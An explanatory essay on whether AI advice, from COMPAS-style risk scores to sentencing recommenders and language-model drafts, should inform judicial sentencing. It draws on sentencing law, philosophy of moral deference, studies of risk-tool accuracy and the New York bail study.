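# Whether AI advice should inform judicial sentencing and other moral decisions

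## What does a judge decide at sentencing, and what kinds of AI advice exist?

At sentencing, a court decides the punishment for someone who has been convicted or has pleaded guilty. The judge relies partly on facts, such as what the offender did and their criminal record, and partly on a view of what the offence deserves. Some courts now give judges AI advice at this stage. AI advice means any output from an AI system or statistical tool that goes to a person who makes the final decision, from a simple points score to a chatbot's essay. Doctors and officials also receive such advice.

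Sentencing is hard to advise on because it mixes technical, moral and legal questions. A technical question has an answer that someone could in principle check against facts, such as whether a person will be arrested again within two years. A moral question is about what is right, fair or deserved, such as whether a victim's fear justifies a longer sentence, and facts alone do not settle it. A legal question is about what the rules permit or require.

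### From conviction to sentence

England and Wales set out the process in unusual detail. Under the *Sentencing Act 2020*, a court weighing an offence's seriousness must consider the offender's culpability (how blameworthy they were) and the harm the offence caused, or that the offender intended or could have foreseen. The court must also follow any relevant sentencing guideline, unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. A guideline for a particular offence gives an overall range and often divides it into categories of seriousness, each with a starting point and a narrower range. The judge picks the category that most resembles the case and adjusts from its starting point. To follow the guideline, the judge must stay within the range for the whole offence, but not necessarily within the range for the category.

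*R v Corey Morgan* (2026), a Court of Appeal judgment, shows the steps in a real case. Morgan, aged 20 at the time, had chased and repeatedly rammed a car carrying his partner or recent ex-partner, her pregnant friend and the friend's young child. The guideline for dangerous driving gave a starting point of 18 months in prison. The judge raised this to 21 months for aggravating features, including drink, the deliberate ramming and the domestic setting. He then reduced it to 12 months because of Morgan's age, clean record, serious injuries and troubled background, and to eight months for his early guilty plea.

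Only the first of those figures came from the guideline. The judge chose the rest, and the Court of Appeal considered his nine-month reduction very generous. It thought the offence would have justified a sentence of more than 12 months even after credit for the plea. Experienced judges with the same facts and guideline still disagreed. Lawyers call this room for judgment judicial discretion.

The law limits a judge's choice of sentence, and Morgan's judge missed one of those limits. Since 22 March 2026 the *Sentencing Act 2026* has required courts, with some exemptions, to suspend any prison term of 12 months or less unless there are exceptional circumstances. An offender with a suspended sentence stays out of prison as long as they meet certain conditions. The judge had sent Morgan to prison immediately without considering the new rule, so the Court of Appeal suspended the sentence. It said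 that before the Act it would have upheld the original sentence.

### Aims that pull apart

The 2020 Act lists five purposes of sentencing for adult offenders: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to those affected by the offence. It does not rank them. The American federal rule, section 3553 of govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lists similar purposes and requires a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve them. Federal judges must also state their reasons in open court.

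Retribution means punishment in proportion to the wrong. Deterrence means discouraging this offender and others from offending. Incapacitation means protecting the public by keeping the offender in prison, and rehabilitation means helping the person to live without offending. Mercy, the willingness to punish someone less than they deserve, is on neither statute's list. Judges tend to show it through mitigation, as when Morgan's judge told him he would reduce the term "because of all your difficulties".

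Donohue (2019) observes in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* that these aims agree only occasionally. In Morgan's case, for example, the terror of the people in the other car was a reason for a long term on retributive grounds. Rehabilitation weighed against one, since he was 21 by then, had no convictions, and had worked for one week since leaving school. The pre-sentence report described him as extremely immature and proposed requirements that he could meet in the community. No further fact about the chase would show which aim should take priority.

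The United States tried to settle in advance how judges should weigh the considerations in every case. Congress created a Sentencing Commission in 1984 to reduce sentencing disparity, meaning different sentences for similar offenders and offences. According to Donohue, the Commission set up two drafting committees in 1986. The crime control committee tried to base a system on deterrence and incapacitation but never produced a workable draft. The just deserts committee tried to list and quantify every harm an offence could cause, and one version of its draft required users to calculate the fourth root of the property damage. The final Guidelines were simpler and relied more on data about past sentences. They were also mandatory, and the top of a sentencing range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25%.

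Judges intensely disliked the Guidelines. According to Donohue, they objected mainly to losing the power to fit a sentence to the person in court, and less to any inaccuracy. The Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005), because mandatory ranges that rested on facts found by a judge violated the right to a jury trial. Federal judges have used this freedom. The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* reports that in one year, 49.7% of sentences fell within the defendant's guideline range, and 32.0% fell outside it without relying on the Guidelines' own provisions for departures.

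### Four kinds of advice

The oldest kind of AI advice is the risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will be rearrested, reconvicted or miss a court date. Pre-sentence reports in England and Wales have included one since the late 1990s. It comes from a system called OASys, which Freiberger (2024), in *AI be the judge*, describes as an old-fashioned list of instructions that a human could follow by hand. The best-known American example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that shows the judge three bar charts, each with a score from one to ten. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with a COMPAS score on file. He objected that he could not inspect the secret method, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took account of his sex. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three objections, but it forbade judges to rely on the score alone and required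 that they receive a warning about the tool's limits. Donohue points out that the designers of such tools intended them for decisions about bail and parole, not the length of a sentence. The accuracy of the scores is also disputed.

Statistics on past sentences show a judge what other judges did. In autumn 2021 the US Sentencing Commission released an online platform that its *Judiciary Sentencing Information* page describes as a source of data on "similarly situated defendants". Judges should use it only after working out the guideline range. The law firm Carlton Fields objected almost immediately, in *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, that the platform's averages and medians covered only prison sentences. The objection matters most when the choice is between prison and probation, a sentence served under supervision in the community. If five of ten similar offenders got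 probation and the other five got 12 months in prison, the average prison term would be 12 months, and a judge who saw only that figure could not tell that half of the offenders got probation.

Some AI systems go further and recommend a specific sentence. On 19 February 2020 a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, became the first in the country to use such a system in sentencing. According to SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Sentenced 2 Drug Accused Using Artificial Intelligence*, she entered each man's occupation, marital status, age and previous convictions, along with the weight of the drug. The system recommended ten months for one man, and she imposed twelve. She followed its recommendation of nine months for the other, as Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence* reports. The recommendations drew on a database of cases from Sabah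 and neighbouring Sarawak between 2014 and 2019. Freiberger explains that if every armed robbery in the data brought ten years, a system that learns from past sentences will suggest ten years for the next armed robber. It will also reproduce any bias in the old sentences.

The newest kind of AI advice is the reasoning or draft of a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions and writes documents in ordinary language. Donohue proposed in 2019 that researchers develop AI assistants for judges, which would counter their cognitive biases and open a dialogue among the people with a stake in the sentence. In September 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom described an early and much narrower use. He had asked several language models what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, because a robber's guideline sentence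 depended on the phrase. He did not ask how long the man should spend in prison, but a model can produce an answer to that question just as readily, with reasons.

### Informing, recommending and deciding

These kinds of advice leave the judge with different amounts of work. Advice informs a decision when it supplies one input and leaves the weighing to the judge. It recommends when it names an outcome that the judge can adopt or override. An override is any decision that departs from the advice. A system makes the decision when nobody has a real power to depart from its output. Risk scores and past-sentence statistics are meant to inform. The Sabah system recommends, and the magistrate overrode it by imposing 12 months instead of ten. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* notes that officials there stress that the system should guide judges and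 not replace them. The mandatory American Guidelines, which involved no computer, came close to making the decision. Donohue writes that the judge's only task was to enter data into the Commission's tables and read off a narrow range.

A tool's label does not guarantee how judges will use it. Donohue's main worry about COMPAS is that a precise score can outweigh things that are harder to quantify, and that this score is relevant only to incapacitation. A judge who starts from it may come to treat preventing future crime as the purpose of the sentence, which he calls "philosophy anchoring". This psychological argument needs evidence of how judges actually respond, but it shows how a tool meant only to inform could act as a recommendation. The defence lawyer in Sabah similarly complained that the system "might affect the court's thinking". Language models are even harder to classify because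 they can inform a judge by summarising the facts or make a recommendation by drafting a decision with a specific penalty. If a busy judge signs that draft without reading it closely, the model has in effect decided the sentence.

### An invented case

This section uses an invented case as a running example. A court convicts a 24-year-old of burglary. The offender's risk score corresponds to a 35% chance of rearrest within two years, which means that about 35 of every 100 people with the same score would be arrested again in that time. The offender is the sole carer of a child. The victim is now afraid at home. The judge must choose between probation and 12 months in prison.

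The case is set in a fictional country whose law lets the judge impose either sentence after considering all the aims above. In England and Wales, the 2026 Act would largely settle the case, because a judge would normally have to suspend a 12-month term.

| Fact | Technical question | Legal question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burglary | What did the offender take or damage, and was there a plan? | Which range and starting point apply? | What does this offence deserve? |
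| 35% estimated risk | Is the estimate accurate, and would prison or probation lower the risk more? | May the court use a risk estimate, and for what purpose? | How much liberty may someone lose over offences they have not committed? |
| Sole care of a child | Who would look after the child, and how would the child fare? | Does caring for a child count as mitigation? | How far should a child's interests reduce a parent's punishment? |
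| The victim's fear | How severe is it, and would either sentence ease it? | Does it count as harm from the offence? | How much should it add to the sentence? |

There is already evidence on some of the technical questions. The Prison Reform Trust's *Presumption to suspend short sentences comes into force* (2026) cites Ministry of Justice findings that people on community orders are reconvicted less often than people who serve short prison terms. The Trust campaigns for less use of prison, and comparing the rates alone would prove little if courts had sent the riskier offenders to prison, but better data can answer this question. On the victim's fear, the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* suggests that a milder sentence which recognises the harm may be better received than a harsher one that seems perfunctory. Whether that holds for this victim is also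 a question of fact, but how much weight her fear should have against the child's need for a parent is a question of values.

The four kinds of advice address different parts of the table. The 35% figure helps with part of one technical question. Past-sentence statistics would show what other judges did with similar burglars, which helps with consistency but doesn't establish whether those judges were right. A proposed sentence of 12 months implies a position on every row, including the moral column, but the judge can't tell from the number alone what that position is. A language model's draft might explain the position, which would give the judge reasons to examine as well as a figure.

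## Why might following moral advice differ from following technical advice?

A judge who accepts the 35% estimate in the burglary case takes a fact on trust. A judge who also accepts a 12-month sentence simply because an adviser proposed it, without judging the reasons, takes a moral conclusion on trust. This is called moral deference. Many philosophers think something is wrong with it even when the adviser is right, though they disagree about what. Others think the worry is mistaken.

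### Google Maps and Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app called Google Morals that correctly answers moral questions, such as whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the animal's suffering. Few people see anything wrong with using Google Maps to find a restaurant, but using Google Morals strikes many as worse. Howell assumes that moral questions have objectively correct answers and that some people know many of them, so the unease must come from something other than the belief that morality is only opinion.

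He claims only that when someone defers on a moral question, it would have been better to reach the same belief without deferring, which isn't generally true of directions to a restaurant. He accepts that young children have to defer on moral matters, that sociopaths often should, and that anyone in an emergency should too. Even in ordinary life, he allows that a person who can't work out the answer without great sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, because otherwise they risk doing something impermissible.

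In the narrow sense used here, a person defers only if their belief continues to rest on what someone else believes. A judge who adopts an adviser's conclusion because they find the argument convincing has taken advice but has not deferred. Since a language model's draft comes with reasons, one judge could defer to it while another could use it to think the case through.

Howell also describes a man with amnesia who discovers what he used to think his wife's name was. He should probably believe it. But if he discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to take up that belief again for that reason alone. Fear of manipulation can't explain the oddness, because the adviser is his own earlier self.

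### Better facts or better values

Much of what looks like moral deference is deference about facts. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath calls this impure deference in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. For example, a history student who writes down the professor's view that a certain Nazi was the worst of them all accepts a moral claim, but only because the professor knows more about what each man did. Pure deference means accepting someone's moral verdict because they judge better, when both people already know the same facts. McGrath's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is immoral. If someone asked him why he had turned left, "my wife has a better sense of direction" would be a normal answer, but a similar answer about his vegetarianism sounds strange.

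Howell divides the purer cases into derivative and foundational deference. In derivative deference, the adviser applies values that the person already holds. For example, someone who believes in both honesty and honouring one's parents might ask a priest whether to lie to their parents about how well the parents raised their children. The priest works out which value should prevail. In foundational deference, the adviser supplies a value that the person did not have before. Howell finds foundational deference the most troubling. He finds derivative deference somewhat troubling, and more so when the person doesn't know which values the adviser applied.

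The judge in the burglary case could defer in any of these ways. The judge may believe that a parent should not go to prison for this offence if the child would have to go into care. If a social worker says the child would, and the judge therefore chooses probation, the judge has deferred about a fact. If the judge ranks the child's welfare above punishment but below public safety, and asks an AI system to apply that ranking, the deference is derivative. It is foundational if the judge has no view on how much the child's welfare should count and accepts the system's weighting. A recommendation of 12 months without reasons might reflect better facts, the judge's own priorities, or priorities the judge would reject if they were stated.

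### Belief without understanding

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills offers one explanation of the unease about deferring to moral advice, which is that someone who defers may come to know that an act is wrong but does not understand why. Her paper *Moral Testimony* (2013) surveys this explanation alongside several others, including the possibility that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. In her account, as Howell sets it out, understanding is a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the facts that make the act wrong to the conclusion and back, and do the same in a similar case.

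The last of these abilities matters a good deal in court. Suppose the next burglar cares for a disabled parent instead of a child. A judge who understood why the child mattered in the first case could work out how far the same reasons apply, while one who had merely accepted the adviser's answer would have to ask again.

Even if Hills is right, people should not necessarily ignore moral advice. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that advice alone gives at most knowledge. It argues that this makes relying on advice less than ideal, but does not show that a person would do better to disregard a reliable adviser. A judge gains no understanding by ignoring good advice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that testimony can itself be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and not merely deferential.

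Howell tests the explanation with two invented characters. Sam has written two brilliant dissertations, one defending utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences, and one defending duties that limit what people may do for the sake of good consequences. He can't choose between the theories, so he asks Google Morals which is true. Sam can then explain every verdict as well as anyone, but Howell thinks something is still missing. Ursula has no theory and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it. Howell finds her admirable even though she lacks much of what Hills requires. If he is right, understanding can't be the whole explanation. Ursula might still make a poor judge, because a judge has to explain the sentence to the person who will serve it.

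### Belief cut off from character

Howell himself argues that deference leaves a moral belief isolated from the rest of the person. Good people act from settled feelings, motives and intuitions, and a belief taken from an app may not connect with any of these. He compares this to learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but feeling nothing when hearing it. A psychopath could learn from Google Morals that causing suffering is wrong and still not care. An isolated belief may also conflict with the person's other moral beliefs without their noticing, which makes their praise and blame unpredictable and the person hard to trust.

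McGrath answered part of this when she told Pierson and Gibert that motivation normally follows belief. Someone who realises that they owe another person more respect, for example, begins to behave differently. If an adviser can pass on the belief, the feelings and motives may follow. Howell says only that nothing guarantees they will, so the two partly disagree about how people's minds work.

The character explanation is weaker for sentencing than it first looks, because Howell locates the flaw in the person who defers and not in the act, while the defendant mainly needs a fair sentence. Unpredictability matters more for courts, because a judge who defers in some cases and reasons independently in others may treat similar offenders differently. But a judge who always deferred to one consistent system might be more predictable than one who never did. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and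 Collective Moral Governance*, argues that a moderate distrust of moral testimony is justified, but that the leading explanations for it, including those based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, all fail.

### How would anyone recognise a moral expert?

McGrath's main worry is the practical difficulty of checking whether a moral adviser is reliable. People can check a weather app by going outside, and a cobbler by wearing the shoes. Her contrasting example is the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard, whose theories lead to different verdicts. To decide which of them is more reliable, a person has to use their own moral judgment, which was already in doubt. Pierson and Gibert point out that, as a result, someone with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisers whose judgment is also poor, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find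 a good navigator.

Other signs of expertise don't solve the problem. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, explain that track records, qualifications, reputation and expert consensus all presuppose agreement on how to measure reliability, which is often missing in ethics. They also report a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers in almost 100 countries. Most believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what it is, and almost half thought philosophers have both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right. But philosophers may not be the best judges of their own expertise. McGrath notes that professors with every relevant qualification still contradict one another on moral questions, so some of them must be wrong.

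One response is to test how an adviser reasons and leave open whether its conclusions are correct. Bina and colleagues describe six capacities that Schaefer and Savulescu proposed for a reliable moral judge: logical consistency, a grasp of moral concepts, command of the facts, openness to revision, empathy and the avoidance of bias. An evaluator could check some of these in an AI system. The system would fail if it recommended prison for one burglar and probation for another when their files differed only in the offenders' names. A pass would be less informative, because a system could apply the wrong values consistently.

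McGrath offers another way to assess an adviser. If a judge has disagreed with an adviser in ten past cases and, after further thought, come to agree in eight of them, the judge has some reason to think the adviser is right when they disagree again. This method needs no outside standard, but it measures only how well the adviser's views match the judge's later opinions. A judge who reads the same system's arguments every week might come to accept them because they have become familiar.

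Howell doubts that the difficulty of finding experts explains the original unease. People often trust scientists whose records they cannot assess, and Google Morals would still seem objectionable if everyone knew it was reliable. He is probably right about the thought experiment, but courts have no adviser that everyone knows to be reliable on moral questions. For a real judge, the lack of an independent check on the advice is therefore a stronger objection to deferring than any character flaw that deferring would reveal.

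### Arguments for deferring

McGrath does not think that moral deference differs in principle from other deference, and the philosopher Paddy McShane agrees. McGrath argues that if moral questions have correct answers, some people will be better at finding them. If moral philosophers had a breakthrough and came to agree, it might become much easier to identify the experts. Deference about ordinary facts can also look strange, as when two people are looking out of the same window and one takes the other's word for the weather.

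David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people should sometimes defer to others' moral judgment. He imagines that whenever a war breaks out, he at first thinks his own country's part in it is justified, and within weeks is ashamed of having thought so. A colleague sees the objections from the start. When the next war begins and Enoch must cast a deciding vote on its funding, he thinks he should follow the colleague, even though the war seems justified to him at the time, because relying on his own judgment would expose other people to a needless risk of being wronged.

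The argument has force in sentencing, because the offender and the victim suffer most from a judge's mistake. It would be self-indulgent for a judge to reject better advice in order to exercise their own moral capacities. But Enoch trusts the colleague in his example because he expects to agree with him once the patriotic mood has passed, so his own considered judgment is still the test. A judge who knows that they pass harsher sentences after hearing a distressing victim statement, and later regret them, could sensibly rely on a calmer colleague in the same way. That would not justify deferring to a system whose record on such cases the judge has never assessed.

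Paulina Sliwa (2012) gives everyday examples of people asking for moral advice. In one, an engaged couple ask their siblings whether it would be acceptable to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. In another, a journalist asks how much to tell her family about a dangerous assignment. Nobody thinks worse of them for asking. But much of what they need to know is factual, such as how the parents would react, and they may also want to test a decision they have half made. The examples show that moral advice is normal and useful, but not that people normally accept a moral verdict without judging the reasons for it.

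### Advice as a reason to look again

In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the view that it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on someone else's word, but that it can be reasonable to revise one. They distinguish first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, from higher-order evidence, which bears on whether a person has responded properly to the evidence they already have. For example, if a diner calculates their share of a bill as £17.88 and nine equally competent companions all get £17.99, the diner should suspect an error in their own arithmetic.

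Moral advice could work the same way. Suppose the judge in the burglary case is inclined towards 12 months in prison, and a language model given the same file recommends probation. On this view, the judge should become less confident and re-examine the decision, rather than switch to probation because the model recommended it. The judge should check, for instance, whether the victim's fear led them to give the child's needs too little weight.

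A judge who responds to advice only by becoming less sure avoids most of the objections to deference. They have not adopted a new moral belief that they fail to understand or feel. They also keep their autonomy, since checking whether one's own reasoning is reliable is part of thinking for oneself. Lee and colleagues argue only that the usual objections to moral deference do not refute this view, and they do not claim to have proved it.

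Lee and colleagues work with cases in which the adviser is about as reliable as the person it advises. That person must still judge whether the adviser is that reliable, which is a milder form of the problem of recognising a moral expert. Lee and colleagues also accept that extra opinions add little if they are not independent. Ten answers from one language model therefore should not count as ten independent opinions, and two systems that learned from the same past sentencing decisions may share the same mistakes.

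Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest a further condition that applies only to moral advice, which is that the adviser should live by their own moral judgments. They imagine a man with reliable moral judgment who sincerely says that eating meat is wrong, yet eats nothing but steak and invests in factory farms. They think his opinion should count for less than that of someone who lives by it, although they acknowledge that not everyone shares this intuition. The condition is hard to apply to an AI system that has no comparable life of its own.

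The view also leaves one problem open for judges. A judge who is unsure can take more time or ask for another report but must eventually pass a sentence, whereas a private person who becomes unsure about the ethics of eating meat can stay unsure.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

People who accept moral advice must still decide how to use it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two models for using the output of an AI system that outperforms human experts on factual questions. On the replacement model, which he calls AI preemptionism, the output replaces the user's own reasons. On the total-evidence model, it counts as one reason among others, though often a weighty one.

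The case for replacing a judge's judgment with a tool's rests on track records. A tool might correctly predict in 80 of 100 cases whether someone will be rearrested, and a judge might override it in ten of them. If the tool was wrong in only two of those ten, the overrides lose eight correct answers and gain two, so the total falls to 74. If it was wrong in seven, the total rises to 84. On a yes-or-no question, overrides improve accuracy only when the tool is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A judge who can't identify cases where the tool is more likely wrong than right would do better to follow it every time.

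Lange nevertheless argues that users should not replace their own reasoning with the system's advice. The system may lack information that the user has, and a strong record can lead users to assume that its advice already accounts for everything. It also shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no way to check it.

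Lange's alternative is to defer by default unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider. Where none of these applies, the user defers under both models, but Lange's user has to keep looking for reasons not to.

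The burglary case shows how this works on a technical question. On the replacement model, the judge adopts the 35% estimate and sets aside any impression that the offender is unlikely to reoffend. On the total-evidence model, the judge starts from 35% and checks Lange's four grounds. The judge would have reason to depart from the figure if the developers had tested the tool only on people leaving prison, if it had overestimated risk for people in their twenties, if a probation officer with an equally good record put the chance at 20%, or if the offender had started drug treatment after the score was calculated. The offender's age alone would not be a reason to depart from the figure if the tool had already taken it into account.

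Now suppose the system also gives 12 months as the right sentence. The argument for replacement depends on a record of correct answers, and there is no agreed way to compile one for what burglars deserve. Lange's own conditions would also rule out deferring to the system, because the moral question lies outside any area in which it has been validated.

The total-evidence model fits better, but it could lead the judge to count the same facts twice. The system presumably based its recommendation on facts such as the burglary and the victim's fear, which the judge might already be weighing when adding the recommendation as an extra reason for prison. It makes more sense to use the recommendation as Lee and colleagues suggest, as a prompt for judges to check their own weighing. If the system also gives reasons, the judge can assess each directly. One reason might be that the child would have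 to move away from the only other relative they know. Once the judge has confirmed that fact, it is a reason in itself, whatever the system concluded from it.

### What is different for a judge

Judges already follow moral decisions made by others. A statute or precedent (earlier rulings that bind or guide a court) may require a sentence that the judge considers too harsh. It might seem inconsistent to accept this but object to judges following an AI system.

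McGrath distinguishes the authority physicists have because they know more about physics from the authority a legislature has because it is entitled to decide, whether or not it knows best. A judge can apply a statute without believing that it is morally right, and can say so. An AI adviser is not entitled to decide. If lawmakers gave its output legal force, the authority would come from them, not from the quality of its moral judgment. Without such a law, the adviser would need authority based on knowledge, as physicists have, and no one has a good way to show that it has this authority on moral questions.

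The judge's office also makes more plausible an explanation that Howell rejects for people in general, that those who defer on moral questions may be failing to do their job. He compares them to a surgeon who arrives with a medical textbook. Even if the surgeon uses the book flawlessly, the patient may feel that knowing the material was the surgeon's job. Howell replies that ordinary people never signed up to be deep moral thinkers, and that someone who doubts their own competence could fairly say that they quit. But a judge did sign up for a job that includes choosing between probation and prison where the law leaves that choice open. A judge who doesn't want to make the choice can't keep the post and pass the choice to an AI system.

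Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues more hopefully that because AI systems can't bear responsibility, people can't offload moral judgment onto them and so have an incentive to keep thinking for themselves. The incentive may be real, but a judge who will take the blame for a bad sentence can still sign a draft without thinking about it. Experiments can test whether people actually defer less on moral questions.

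Judges also owe reasons to the offender, the victim and any court that hears an appeal. A judge can justify using the 35% estimate by saying that it came from a tested tool and explaining how accurate the tool has been. "The system recommended it" is a much poorer answer to an offender who asks why 12 months in prison was worth taking a parent away from a child. It identifies the source of the sentence but gives no reason for it that the offender could challenge.

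## How much of a risk score is fact, and how much is a value judgment?

A judge who relies on the 35% estimate in the burglary case treats it as a fact about how often people with the same score are arrested again, which researchers can check against records. But the people who built the tool chose what to count as reoffending and whom to compare the offender with, and the figure doesn't settle how much risk is too much.

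### From a questionnaire to a score

COMPAS, the American tool used in Loomis's case, turns a person's criminal record and questionnaire answers into separate scores for different outcomes. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), the score for general recidivism (a return to any kind of offending) is based mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency. The score for violent recidivism is based mainly on past violence, past non-compliance, problems with work or education, current age and age at first arrest.

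The violent score is a weighted sum. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, weighted each item by how strongly it correlated with later violent offences in the company's data. Age has a negative weight, so being older lowers the score. The company keeps the weights secret, but an example with invented ones shows the method. Suppose a tool adds 2 points for each past violent offence and subtracts 0.1 for each year of age. A 24-year-old with one such offence scores 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and a 44-year-old with the same record scores 2 − 4.4 = −2.4, so the tool ranks the younger person as riskier.

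A raw total like −0.4 means little by itself, so the software compares it with the totals of a reference group, called a norm group, and converts it to a score from one to ten. A score of 8 means that the person's total is higher than those of roughly 70% of the group, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe's *FAQ Document* (2012) lists several norm groups that an agency can choose from when it sets up the software, including people in prison, in jail and under supervision in the community. If prisoners have higher totals than people on probation, the same burglar could score 8 when compared with people on probation and 5 when compared with prisoners.

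The labels involve another choice. For the COMPAS scale on missed court dates, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Those cut points put about 30% of the norm group in the high-risk category, however many of them actually miss court.

To turn a score into a probability, researchers have to follow people who received it and count how many are rearrested. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services did this for 16,303 people who began probation in 2009. About a tenth of them had each score, as intended, and the rearrest rate rose with each step up the scale. The burglar's 35% is a group rate of this kind, and nobody knows whether this particular offender will be rearrested.

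### Arrests and offences

Courts want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but researchers can count only the crimes that reach official records. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021), for example, measures recidivism by rearrest. That measure leaves out people who offend without getting caught and includes people the police arrest by mistake.

A risk score also depends on where the police look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that differences in police resources can widen the gap between recorded and actual crime. Suppose 40 of every 100 released offenders in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. If the police catch half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates will be 20% and 10%. A tool trained on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as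 twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Counting convictions instead of arrests would exclude many mistaken arrests, but it would miss even more of the offences that people commit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing. That outcome matters for bail but has little bearing on sentencing.

### How accurate are the scores?

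Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. With an AUC of 0.70, the reoffender has the higher score in about 70 of every 100 such pairs. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and rated their accuracy as typically good to excellent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies covering 597,665 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement from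 the tool's developers, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and the reviewers rated overall performance as poor to moderate.

The tone differs partly because there is no agreed standard for a good AUC. Fazel and colleagues also found that small studies and studies by developers tended to report better results, and that 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias. In ten of the 16, researchers could usually see arrests in only one American state, so anyone who moved away and reoffended was counted as not having reoffended. Only one of the 16 tested COMPAS. The only eligible studies of OASys, the system used for English pre-sentence reports, came from its own developers. The reviewers nevertheless accept that such tools typically predict better than people relying on unstructured judgment.

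An AUC measures only whether a tool ranks people in the right order. If a developer halved every estimate, so that 70% became 35% and 40% became 20%, the order and the AUC would stay the same. A judge who reads "35%" needs to know whether about 35 of every 100 people with that estimate reoffend, which is called calibration. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. If the burglar's tool exaggerated risk to the same degree, the true figure would be about 18%.

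Accuracy also depends on which outcome a tool predicts. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), a study by the news organisation ProPublica, compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what people did over the next two years. It found that the tool's predictions of recidivism were correct 61% of the time, but its predictions of violent recidivism only 20% of the time. Some critics conclude that violent crime is too rare to predict. Desmarais and her co-authors reply that pretrial tools predict it much better than chance. Both sides have a point. If 5% of all defendants commit a violent offence and 20% of those flagged by a tool do so, the flagged group has four times the average risk, but the tool is wrong about four in five of the people it flags.

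### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that predictions could improve court decisions comes from bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a program on some cases and tested it on others. The program combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It predicted whether a defendant would miss court, because New York law told bail judges to consider only that risk. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so its headline figures are easy to misread.

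The program's AUC was 0.707, which is ordinary for a risk tool, but the judges' decisions could have been much better. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. The researchers simulated a policy of releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. If courts had still released 73.6% of defendants, the rate of missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7%. Courts could instead have kept that rate unchanged and reduced the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a cut of about 42%.

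Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the simulation assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption could be wrong if judges noticed things that the records left out. The researchers give the example of gang tattoos. If judges jailed every young defendant with one, the young people they released would be safer than those they jailed, and the program would underestimate the danger of releasing all young defendants.

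Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to get around this. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers knew how the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges had behaved, and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. When the simulation jailed as many people as the second most lenient fifth of judges did, missed court dates fell by 20.1%, compared with 9.9% under those judges.

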